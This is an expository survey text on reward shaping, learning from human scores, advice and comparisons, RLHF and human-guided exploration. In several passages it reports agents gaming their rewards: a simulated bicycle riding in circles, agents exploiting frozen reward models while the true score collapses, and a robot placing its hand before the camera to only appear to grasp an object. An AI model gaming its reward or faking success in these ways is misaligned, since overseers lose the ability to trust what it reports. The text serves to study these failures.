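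$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero where the rollout ends, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent did in between. In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Shaping therefore changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

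The order of the actions stays the same, so the same policies are best with or without shaping. Ng and colleagues also proved that if an extra reward for moving between states doesn't have this form, it can make a worse policy look best in some task. A designer who knows nothing else about the task therefore can't rely on such a reward.

In the three-step corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose the three positions have potentials 0, 0.5 and 1, and the far end has potential 0. In each lap, the agent chooses two correct doors and then deliberately chooses a wrong one.

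| Move | Flat bonus for progress | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| First position to second | +0.5 | +0.45 |
| Second position to third | +0.5 | +0.40 |
| Wrong door, back to the start | 0 | −1.00 |
| Discounted total for the lap | +0.95 | 0 |

With the flat bonus, the agent gains 0.95 on its first lap and can go round again. Potential-based shaping later subtracts all the reward it added, and walking straight to the end earns 0.81, the same as without shaping.

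The designer should set the potential to zero at the end of a rollout, even when a time limit ends it. If a time limit stops the agent at the third position and the designer still counts that position's potential as 1, the agent keeps an extra reward for being there, which can change which policy is best.

The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. An agent that starts with its shaped estimates at zero behaves as if it had started with the unshaped estimate $\Phi(s)$ for every action, so a potential works like an initial guess at the value of each state. The ideal guess is the true value, which is 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in this corridor. With that potential, each right door earns a shaped reward of 0 and each wrong door a negative one, so the agent can recognise a wrong door after a single try. But a designer who knows those values has already solved the task, and a person usually has only a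 rough idea of which states are promising.

Suppose a person wrongly believes that the ten light switches matter and assigns a higher potential to states with more lights on. The agent will waste time turning on lights, but the best route through the corridor will stay the same.

### Riding in circles

The best-known example of unsafe shaping comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalise riding away from it, so the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward again and again.

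Suppose an agent earns 0.01 for each metre it moves closer to a distant goal worth 1, with no penalty for moving away. If it walks in a circle 20 metres across, it gets about 20 metres closer on one half and about 20 metres farther away on the other. Each lap earns 0.2, so after five laps the agent has earned as much as the goal is worth, and it can keep circling. A designer could prevent this by using the negative of the distance as the potential. Without discounting, the agent would then lose on the second half of the circle exactly what it gained on the first.

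Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe a similar failure in a boat-racing game, where an agent learned to hit targets along the track for points instead of finishing the race.

### Adding people's scores to the reward

Human scores can create such loops too, because people usually score actions rather than calculate differences in potential. Xiao and colleagues had this problem with FRESH, in which a person watched recordings of an agent playing Atari games and marked states and actions as good or bad. An ensemble of networks learned to predict these labels, and the system added the predictions to the game's reward when the networks agreed closely enough.

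Early in training, the agent could get stuck repeating the same situations to collect the extra reward. Xiao and colleagues discouraged this by penalising the agent whenever the screen hardly changed. They suggest converting the predictions into a potential-based reward as a more general remedy.

People gave the feedback, starting with 500 labels for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing and adding more during training. The agent averaged 187 points in Bowling, compared with about 154 for an expert human player and 70.5 for a similar algorithm without human labels. In Skiing it matched the expert and outscored a policy that simply followed the network's prediction of the best action, so the agent learned something from the game's reward that the labels had not taught it.

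In Bowling, labels for actions alone worked almost as well as labels for both states and actions, but labels for states alone weren't enough. This fits the game, where the player chooses where to release the ball and how to steer it.

GUIDE, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, collects scores in real time. A person watches the agent and moves a mouse over a window to show how well it is doing at each moment. The system shifts the scores back by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time, then adds them to the task's own reward:

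$$r_t = r_t^{\text{human}} + r_t^{\text{env}}$$

Meanwhile, a second network learns to imitate the person's scores. After ten minutes it replaces the person, and training continues for another ten.

Fifty people with no previous experience of the tasks or the algorithm scored agents in a version of Bowling and in two maze tasks, finding a treasure and catching an opponent in hide-and-seek. GUIDE was compared with DDPG, an off-policy method for actions that can take any value in a range, such as a direction. GUIDE also uses DDPG, so the human scores were the main difference between the two.

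In Bowling, the scores made little difference. In the mazes, they raised the success rate by up to 30%, and agents reached the level of the unguided ones in half the training time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, the guided agents still did much better than the unguided ones, though people who did better on tests of spatial reasoning and other cognitive skills trained better agents.

GUIDE also beat a version of TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. But the TAMER agent received coarser scores and didn't use the task's own reward, so the comparison doesn't show which interpretation of a score is best.

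After two minutes of human scoring, agents trained by the 15 people with the best test results uncovered the treasure maze faster than unguided agents. The unguided agents caught up later in training, so the scores mainly helped agents learn to explore the maze sooner.

Adding the scores to the reward gives up potential-based shaping's guarantee that the optimal policy won't change, so an agent might learn to wander in circles collecting praise. In the maze tasks, a penalty of 1 per step reduces this danger. If a person's score can't exceed 1, praise can at most cancel the penalty, so wandering earns no more than 0, while finding the treasure earns 10. In a task without such a penalty, the same scores could make wandering worthwhile.

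Replacing the person with a network also assumes that the person's scores follow a fixed rule. A trainer who praised a skill early on and then stopped would give the network contradictory examples. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people's standards often change during training.

### Advice that changes only the action

Advice can avoid these problems by leaving the reward alone and changing only what the agent tries. Scholten, Wout and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration*, present a method of this kind called PPMP. The person can tell the agent to increase or decrease an action, for example to push harder, but doesn't have to say by how much. The agent then takes the action

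$$a = a_p + \hat e\,h$$

where $a_p$ is the action it was about to take, $h$ is +1 or −1 according to the advice, and $\hat e$ is the size of the correction.

The size of the correction depends on how uncertain the agent is. The policy network has ten outputs that each propose an action, and the more they disagree, the larger the correction. It varies from a quarter to three quarters of the action's full range, so even the smallest correction is large enough for the person to see that the advice had an effect.

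A second network learns to predict the corrected actions, so the advice also helps when the person says nothing. The agent then chooses between the predicted action and the policy's own, taking whichever its value network rates higher. As the policy improves, the agent relies less on the advice.

The tests used three simulated control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, driving an underpowered car up a hill and landing a spacecraft. The car task has a deceptive reward. Each push brings a small penalty and only reaching the flag earns a positive reward, so an agent that hasn't found the flag scores highest by staying still. Advice to push can lead it to the flag without changing the penalty or the reward.

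Most of the advice came from a simulated trainer that compared the agent's actions with those of a fully trained policy. PPMP learned faster than both DDPG and a method that learns only from corrections. When more than 10% of the advice was wrong, the corrections-only method failed, but PPMP was hardly affected. Scholten and colleagues also tested PPMP with three people over 12 runs and found similar results. On the car task, performance sometimes fell after early success, presumably because participants thought the agent had finished learning and stopped helping.

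In another test, the simulated trainer knew how to fly the spacecraft but not how to land it. The agent learned to land by itself and so scored about 100 points more than the trainer could. Because the advice only influenced where the agent searched, the trainer's ability didn't limit the agent's final performance.

### A learned adviser for every second episode

Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, also use directional advice such as "more to the left", but collect it before reinforcement learning starts. The agent acts at random in many different states while a trainer says in which direction each action should change, or that it is already right. A network called the feedback model learns to predict this advice. It can then improve an action several times in a row without asking the trainer again:

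$$a_{k+1} = a_k + \phi(s, a_k)$$

Here $\phi$ is the correction that the model predicts. For a walking robot, the training target for each correction is a turn of 20 degrees. If the robot is about to walk 60 degrees too far to the right, three corrections can put it on course. The process stops when the corrections become very small or after a set number of them.

During reinforcement learning, the feedback model corrects the agent's actions in every second episode. In the other episodes, the agent acts without corrections, so it can still try actions that the model would have prevented. An off-policy algorithm learns from both kinds of episode, using only the task's own reward. The guidance ends after a set number of episodes.

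Schiavi and colleagues tested this in simulation on two tasks with sparse rewards. In billiards, the agent chose the direction of each shot and earned a reward only when it potted a ball. In the other task, a four-legged robot had to reach a goal up to 15 metres away without hitting anything. Simulated trainers gave all the labels, so the researchers could compare different kinds of feedback over many runs.

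| Task | Directional advice | Scores of good or bad | Demonstrated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billiards | 500–1,000 labels | about five times as many | about the same number |
| Robot navigation | 350–500 labels | almost ten times as many | 50–100 labels |

In billiards, the advice reduced the training needed by about a third. In navigation, the guided agent succeeded, while the agent without guidance learned almost nothing. Demonstrations needed far fewer labels in the navigation task, probably because walking roughly towards the goal works well and is easy to copy.

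An agent can learn from a bad score that a direction is wrong, but not which direction is right, so it makes sense that scoring needs more labels than advice does. But the simulated trainers knew a good answer and gave consistent advice, which people often don't. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how much information each kind of label contains than of how well people can provide it.

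The researchers also gave 500 labels themselves in less than 40 minutes. They used these labels to train a policy in simulation, then ran it on a real robot, which crossed several obstacle courses with only minor scrapes.

Directional advice worked less well when they used it to correct a finished policy in a very different building, again with a simulated trainer. Without corrections, the policy reached the goal 68% of the time. Corrections from the feedback model, with turns of up to 180 degrees allowed, lowered this to 61% and raised collisions from 4% to 21%. A path planner allowed the same turns reached 93%. The building required large changes of direction, and the feedback model was reliable only for small ones. The policy was also no longer learning, so the reward couldn't correct the bad advice as it could have during training.

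## Comparisons as a reward, and behaviour that nobody has seen

Comparing two pieces of behaviour requires less of a person than scoring an agent or advising it. Scoring well requires a steady standard, and people's standards tend to drift as the agent improves. Advising requires knowing what the agent should do next. To compare, a person only has to watch both pieces of behaviour and choose the better one, which people can often do for tasks they couldn't perform themselves.

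Comparisons usually define the agent's goal as well as guiding its search. A network learns from them to score how good behaviour is, and the agent maximises that score. This causes a problem for exploration because people can only compare behaviour the agent has already produced.

### How comparisons train a reward model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on robotics tasks and Atari games without showing them the true reward. They instead used a reward model, a network trained on human judgements to predict how people would rate a behaviour. The model assigns a number to each step in a clip, and the clip's score is the sum of those numbers.

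The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise comparison, connects these scores to people's choices. If two clips score $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

A gap of 0 between the two scores means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the chance. Chess ratings work in a similar way.

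Training makes people's choices as probable as possible under the model. The loss for each comparison is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the clip the person chose. If the model scored that clip 1 point above the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scored the clip 1 point below, the loss is 1.31, and the push to correct the scores is 2.7 times as strong. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability therefore never goes above 95%, and one mistaken answer can't force a huge change in the scores.

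Three processes run side by side throughout training:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to maximise the predicted reward.
2. The system picks pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and a person chooses the better clip in each pair, declares a tie or says they can't tell.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far.

Contractors averaged three to five seconds per comparison, and people had to judge less than 1% of the agent's experience. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward.

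The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were mixed. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level. In Enduro, a driving game, the player has to overtake other cars, which an agent rarely manages by random exploration. People tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their comparisons did better than one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's score. So comparisons can help with exploration when people recognise progress that the reward ignores, although each result with human comparisons comes from a single run.

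### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which it had no reward function. The researchers made the 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour. The robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the agent began with random movements and gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. From each pair of clips, a person chose the one closer to a backflip. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, and the agent trained with it could flip too, but less elegantly.

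In a separate test, they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training and never updated the reward model afterwards. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, explain that the agent kept exploring and reached situations that nobody had judged, and that the reward model sometimes overestimated their value.

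### Can a reward model point beyond what people have seen?

The Pong failure suggests a general argument against using comparisons to guide exploration. People compare only what the agent has done, so the reward model is reliable only for similar behaviour. Good behaviour that the agent has never tried may be very different, so there is no reason to trust the reward model's score for it.

There is good evidence that reward models are unreliable outside the data they were trained on. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) took reward models from successful runs, froze them and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals. They behaved differently from the original agents and found loopholes in the reward models, so the predicted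 reward rose while the true score collapsed.

Maximising a reward model also makes its errors matter more. Suppose the agent can choose among 100 untried behaviours that are all worth 0, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The agent will pick the behaviour with the highest estimate, which will be about 2.5 on average, even though the model's errors average 0.

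If people keep comparing clips, they can correct this kind of error. The agent tries the overrated behaviour, someone sees it and prefers something else, and the reward model lowers its estimate. Ibarz and colleagues found that the agent kept exploiting the reward model's errors only when they froze the model. But comparisons don't correct the estimate for behaviour the model underrates, because the agent avoids that behaviour and nobody sees a clip of it. The greedy learner in the two-armed bandit stopped choosing the better arm for the same reason.

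People also can't correct mistakes they can't see. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

The backflip seems to contradict the argument. An agent that moves at random is very unlikely to do a backflip and land it, so the first clips people compared probably contained no backflip. They must have chosen whichever stumble or partial rotation looked closer to one, and the model must have predicted higher reward for going further in that direction.

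However, people kept comparing the robot's movements as it improved. The model therefore only had to accurately score movements slightly better than those people had already seen, not a full backflip from early stumbles alone. The next comparisons could then correct its errors.

Suppose a person compares rollouts from an agent in the 30-step corridor and can see how far each one gets. The agent has learned the first few doors and picks the next one at random. It needs three rollouts on average to produce one that passes this door and one that doesn't, and a single comparison between them shows which choice was right. If the agent retains what it learns, it gets through the corridor after about 90 rollouts and 30 comparisons, instead of a billion rollouts. The reward model doesn't need to make predictions about door 30 while the agent is still at door 5.

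If the person can't tell one position from another, every failed rollout looks equally bad, and the comparisons carry no more information than the original sparse reward. The comparisons could even do harm if the right door leads somewhere that looks worse. So the argument doesn't hold in general, but it does apply to tasks where the first steps towards good behaviour don't look like progress.

### Varied behaviour before the first comparison

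One remedy is to give people more varied behaviour to compare. At the start of training, an agent mostly twitches at random, and people learn little by choosing between two clips of twitching. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, therefore let the agent explore by itself for 10,000 steps before anyone compared anything. During this time its only reward was

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$$

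where $s^k$ is the $k$-th nearest state in its stored experience. The agent earns more for states that are far from those it has already visited, as in novelty search.

PEBBLE then trains a reward model on the comparisons in the usual way. Its off-policy algorithm reuses old experience, but the rewards attached to that experience go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recalculates all of them after each update.

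With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched the same algorithm trained on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks. A version of Christiano and colleagues' method couldn't match its own algorithm trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons. A program with access to the true reward made the comparisons in these tests. On a four-legged walking task, recalculating the rewards greatly improved the results, and the initial exploration improved them further. The exploration also helped the older method on two of the three tasks, so its benefit didn't depend on the rest of PEBBLE.

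Lee and colleagues also taught the one-legged robot a backflip, using only 50 comparisons, which they made themselves. That is one eighteenth of the earlier number, but the reduction may not be due to varied behaviour alone, because the learning algorithm had also changed.

Like any agent that seeks novelty, this one could waste its initial exploration on the ten light switches. People can then correct it by declaring a tie whenever two clips differ only in their lights, so that the reward model can learn that the lights don't matter.

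### A bonus where reward models disagree

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the agent exploring during the comparisons too. Their method, RUNE, trains three reward models from different random starting weights and gives the agent

$$r = \hat r_{\text{mean}} + \beta_t\, \hat r_{\text{std}}$$

The first term is the average of the three predictions and the second is a bonus for their spread. The weight $\beta_t$ starts at 0.05 and shrinks during training. Each prediction lies between −1 and 1, so the bonus is at most about 0.05 per step. The bonus can therefore attract the agent to behaviour with predicted rewards about as high as the alternatives, but not to behaviour for which all three predictions are low.

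A count bonus rewards unfamiliar states, whereas RUNE rewards behaviour whose value to people is still uncertain. In the light-switch example, RUNE's bonus can disappear after people judge a few comparisons to be ties, once the lights no longer affect any of the three models' predictions.

Liang and colleagues added the bonus to PEBBLE and tested it on simulated robot-arm tasks, again with a program making the comparisons.

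| Task | All comparisons, no bonus | Half the comparisons, no bonus | Half the comparisons, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Open a door | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Unlock a door | 66% | 64% | 80% |
| Close a window | 94% | 86% | 99% |
| Open a drawer | 98% | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 80% | 80% | 90% |

In all six tasks, agents with the bonus and half the comparisons did at least as well as agents with all the comparisons and no bonus. But some of the gaps are small, and each figure is an average of five runs, so a single run can change it by up to 20 points. The 80% average for closing a door has a standard deviation of 40 points, which four perfect runs and one complete failure would produce.

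Ordinary novelty bonuses also helped on these tasks, though less than RUNE. All of these bonuses depend on the agent being able to reach something informative. Three reward models may also predict the same wrong reward, since they learn from the same comparisons, and then the agent gets no bonus for exploring where they are wrong.

### Adding demonstrations

When an agent can't reach informative states by itself, a person can demonstrate how to reach them. Ibarz and colleagues combined comparisons with demonstrations in nine Atari games. The agent first learned to imitate a human player and then improved by maximising the reward predicted by a reward model.

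In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone. With demonstrations, it learned to play both, and even a fifth of the recordings (typically one game) made a significant difference. Across the experiments, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

Human comparisons might still have helped in Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations. In the runs without demonstrations, a program made the comparisons according to the game's score. Christiano and colleagues note that in games with sparse rewards, such comparisons often end in a tie because neither clip contains any points. They therefore give little help to an agent that never reaches the key. A person might have preferred the clip in which the agent got further down the ladder, but Ibarz and colleagues used human comparisons only together with demonstrations.

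Even then, the human comparisons were clearly worse than the program's in three games, including Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors had instructions to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated a fruitless behaviour to collect the predicted reward.

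The contractors may have been right about which direction was promising. But their preference became part of the reward, so the agent could keep earning reward without making progress, like the agent that earned reward by riding a bicycle in circles. Another option is to use comparisons only to choose where the agent searches.

Demonstrations can also supply comparisons without extra work. Ibarz and colleagues paired clips from the human recordings with clips from the early agent and automatically marked the human's as better. This helped in the three games where exploration was hardest, but it hurt in Breakout because the human players had missed the good strategy of tunnelling behind the wall of bricks.

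### Asking about imagined behaviour

People don't have to wait for the agent to do something before they judge it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, present a method called ReQueST, which constructs behaviour for people to judge. It first trains a model of how the environment works on recorded data, usually from random actions. It then searches for an imagined rollout $\tau$ that maximises

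$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how useful a judgement would be, $p(\tau)$ is how plausible the rollout is, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

ReQueST uses four versions of $J$. The first selects behaviour on which several reward models disagree, and the second selects behaviour unlike anything people have judged. The third selects behaviour with the highest predicted reward, so that people can catch overrated behaviour before the agent exploits it. The fourth selects behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which produces examples of dangerous behaviour. People label each step as good, neutral or unsafe instead of comparing two clips, though Reddy and colleagues note that comparisons would also work.

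In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map. It started in the lower left corner, near the goal, during training and in the upper right, near a trap, in the final test. Agents trained on real behaviour had rarely gone near the trap, so nobody had labelled it. Their reward models had learned that moving up and to the right was good, because this led from the training start to the goal, and wrongly predicted that it would still be good beyond the goal.

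In the final test, these agents never reached the goal and got caught in the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent avoided the trap, although it hadn't visited any unsafe states while learning the reward. The labels came from a simulated user, and each result is an average of three runs.

ReQueST lets people judge behaviour the agent has never tried, but only if the environment model can generate it. This was easy on the map, where every state is a pair of coordinates. The task even required $\lambda = 0$, which allows rollouts that jump to places the agent couldn't reach in a single step. In an image-based car-racing game, the best results came from strictly realistic rollouts. If an agent has never got past the fifth door of a corridor, a model trained on its experience can't reliably generate the twentieth.

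### The answer that a language model never writes

Developers also train language models with comparisons, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices to score whole answers. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the usual setup keeps a frozen copy of the model from before RLHF as a reference. The training reward includes a penalty for moving too far from the reference, partly because the reward model is less reliable for unfamiliar kinds of answer.

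For a single prompt, the policy $\pi$ gives each possible answer $y$ a probability $\pi(y)$, and training aims to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

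To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

Substituting this for $r(y)$ in the objective cancels the reference and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

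The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The sum is the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It follows the same exponential rule that an entropy bonus produces in a bandit, except that each answer starts with its reference probability instead of an equal share.

Suppose the reference model almost always gives one ordinary answer with a reward of 0, but once in a million attempts it gives a better answer with a reward of 2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy multiplies the better answer's probability by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, before rescaling. The better answer then has a weight of about 485, compared with about 1 for the ordinary answer, so the best policy gives the better answer 99.8% of the time.

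But training can only reinforce answers that the model produces. The chance that 100,000 samples from the reference contain the better answer at least once is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

So about nine times out of ten, the model never writes the answer it should give almost every time. The same arithmetic applies when an automatic checker provides the reward. Human comparisons add another obstacle, because the reward model may never have learned from anything similar and so may not score the answer highly.

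The calculation assumes that the model keeps sampling from the reference, but training on intermediate answers could require far fewer samples. Suppose the reference gives a slightly better answer once in a thousand attempts, and a model trained to favour that answer gives the best one once in a thousand. The model could then reach the best answer in two stages of about a thousand samples each, instead of one stage of a million. As in the corridor, the people who compare the answers have to see each stage as an improvement.

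Making the model's output more random is a poor solution. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRE* that a language model chooses each piece of text, or token, from a vocabulary of about 150,000, most of which make no sense at any given point. An entropy bonus moves some probability to all of these nonsensical tokens. If a model has a 0.1% chance of choosing one at each step, its chance of avoiding them all is 60% over 512 tokens, but only 0.03% over 8,192.

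They tested this on Countdown, a number puzzle, with a small language model. A weak entropy bonus helped when answers were limited to 32 tokens, but not when the limit was 512. At the 512-token limit, the strongest bonus they tried reduced accuracy from 64% to almost zero. Their own method rewards variety only among tokens that are already plausible under the model, and they report that it also improves results on a preference task. One version counts only the two most likely tokens at each step as plausible, which keeps the text coherent but doesn't encourage answers that depend on a less likely token.

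### People's preference for the familiar

The reward can also make rare answers rarer, because training can exaggerate a preference. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, people tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models ended up writing summaries of the maximum length allowed.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The models trained with RLHF performed better on unfamiliar kinds of input, but their answers to the same prompt were much less varied. This leaves people fewer different answers to compare in the next round, though less variety isn't necessarily a fault, since a good policy should stop giving bad answers.

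Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that part of the narrowing comes from the people who make the comparisons. They found that when two answers were equally correct, people tended to rate the more typical one higher, meaning the one that a language model considered more probable. They describe the learned reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

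where $\alpha$ is the strength of this typicality bias. Putting it into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ raises the exponent above 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 in the one-in-a-million example, the rare answer loses 1.38 of its reward advantage of 2, and its share under the best policy falls from 99.8% to about 0.05%. Better exploration can't fix this, because the best policy under the learned reward now favours the ordinary answer. People would have to judge the answers differently, or the designer would have to correct for the bias.

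The narrowing may be partly reversible. Zhang and colleagues asked models to write several answers with their probabilities, instead of a single answer, and got more varied creative writing without further training. This suggests that preference training had made unusual answers less likely without removing the models' ability to write them.

### Choosing answers that teach the most

When the learned reward is sound, a developer can look for informative answers on purpose. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) do this in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* by changing direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO relies on the formula that expresses the reward through the best policy. When two answers to the same prompt are compared, the term with $Z$ cancels, and the gap in reward is

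$$r(y_1)-r(y_2) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

Putting this gap into the Bradley–Terry formula lets the developer train the policy directly on people's choices.

Xie and colleagues add a term to the training objective that lowers the probability of answers sampled from the reference model. The policy has to move that probability to other answers, so it tries less familiar ones unless the comparisons already show that the familiar ones are better. Xie and colleagues prove that ordinary sampling can need exponentially many comparisons in cases like the one-in-a-million answer, and that their method can avoid this under certain conditions. The proof applies to an idealised version of training, and their experiments with real language models were preliminary.

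In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) choose more carefully which answers people compare. Their best method, a form of Thompson sampling, represents uncertainty with many plausible reward models. It picks one at random and selects the answer that this model rates highest, then repeats the process with another random pick to get a second answer. A person compares the two. The comparison helps to decide between the models when they favour different answers, but there is little left to learn about a prompt once they all favour the same one.

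This method needed far fewer comparisons to reach a given quality of answers than choosing pairs without regard to uncertainty. The comparisons came from a reward model instead of human raters, so the reduction could be different with real people, who are less consistent.

Needing fewer comparisons also doesn't mean that the method finds rarer answers, because it chooses among answers the language model has already written. If the model writes 100 candidates for a prompt, the chance that they include a one-in-a-million answer is only about 1 in 10,000, however well the method chooses.

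## Human judgement of where to search next

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent got stuck because the contractors' preference for promising directions became part of its reward. A designer can instead use such judgements only to decide where the agent searches next.

People can judge unfinished behaviour in at least three ways. They can say which of two states is closer to the goal, whether two behaviours differ in a way that matters, or whether a behaviour is interesting. In the corridor with ten light switches, someone might say that position 12 is closer to the far end than position 9, or that two rollouts that reached position 12 with different lights on are the same in every way that matters. They might also find a locked cupboard beside position 7 interesting and worth another look, without knowing whether it is related to the reward.

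None of these judgements is a reward. An agent that maximised closeness could wait just short of the goal forever. Two behaviours can differ without either being better. The cupboard usually becomes less interesting once the agent has looked inside, whereas reaching the far end is worth the same every time.

### Human Guided Exploration

Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, use judgements of closeness in a method called Human Guided Exploration (HuGE). The agent has to reach a goal state, such as a kitchen in which three particular doors are open. Its policy takes two inputs, the current state and the state it should get to, so the same network can also aim for places along the way. Training repeats five steps:

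1. A person looks at two states the agent has reached and says which is closer to the goal.
2. A network learns from these answers to estimate each state's distance from the goal.
3. The agent picks a frontier state at random, favouring states with a small estimated distance.
4. The policy tries to get to that state, and the agent then acts at random for a while.
5. The policy trains on everything the agent did, without using the person's answers.

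The second step uses the Bradley–Terry formula, as reward models do. The paper's formulas don't make clear whether a larger output means closer or farther. This section treats $d(s)$ as a distance, so smaller means closer, and $-d(s)$ replaces a clip's score in the formula.

The agent then picks a frontier state with probability

$$p(s) = \frac{e^{-\alpha d(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{-\alpha d(s')}}$$

where the sum covers all the states reached so far, and $\alpha$ sets how far the agent trusts the estimates. Suppose it has reached three states, at estimated distances of 1, 2 and 5.

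| Estimated distance | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 44% | 72% |
| 2 | 33% | 36% | 27% |
| 5 | 33% | 20% | 1.3% |

With $\alpha = 1$, the agent starts from the farthest state about once in 76 tries, and with $\alpha = 0.2$ about once in 5. With $\alpha = 0$, it ignores the person. The number of states at each distance also matters. If the agent has reached one state at distance 1 and a thousand at distance 5, it picks the close one only 5% of the time, even with $\alpha = 1$.

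HuGE searches from frontier states much as Go-Explore does, but its policy has to reach them by its own actions rather than by loading saved states. If the policy gets stuck on the way, the random search starts from wherever it stopped.

### Turning failures into examples

The policy learns by hindsight relabelling, which treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another. Suppose the agent aims for position 10 of the corridor and reaches only position 4. The rollout gives little information about how to reach position 10, but it correctly demonstrates how to reach position 4. The designer therefore changes the recorded goal from 10 to 4 and trains the policy on the relabelled rollout.

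Any later state of a rollout can serve as the new goal. If the agent took action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and was in state $s_{t+h}$ after another $h$ steps, the record becomes

$$(s_t,\; a_t,\; g = s_{t+h})$$

which means "to get from $s_t$ to $s_{t+h}$, do $a_t$". A rollout of 50 steps gives more than 1,200 such examples.

There are two common ways to use relabelled records. Hindsight experience replay recalculates the reward for the new goal and gives the result to an off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019) introduced a simpler method, GCSL, which trains the policy to imitate the relabelled records without estimating values. HuGE uses the second approach.

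Relabelling alone doesn't solve the exploration problem. An agent that has practised reaching every corner of one room may still not have learned how to leave it, and Torne and colleagues show an agent trained with GCSL walking into a wall because the commanded goal lay on the other side. The human comparisons are used to move the starting point of the search outwards.

### Simulated labels, a crowd and two robot tasks

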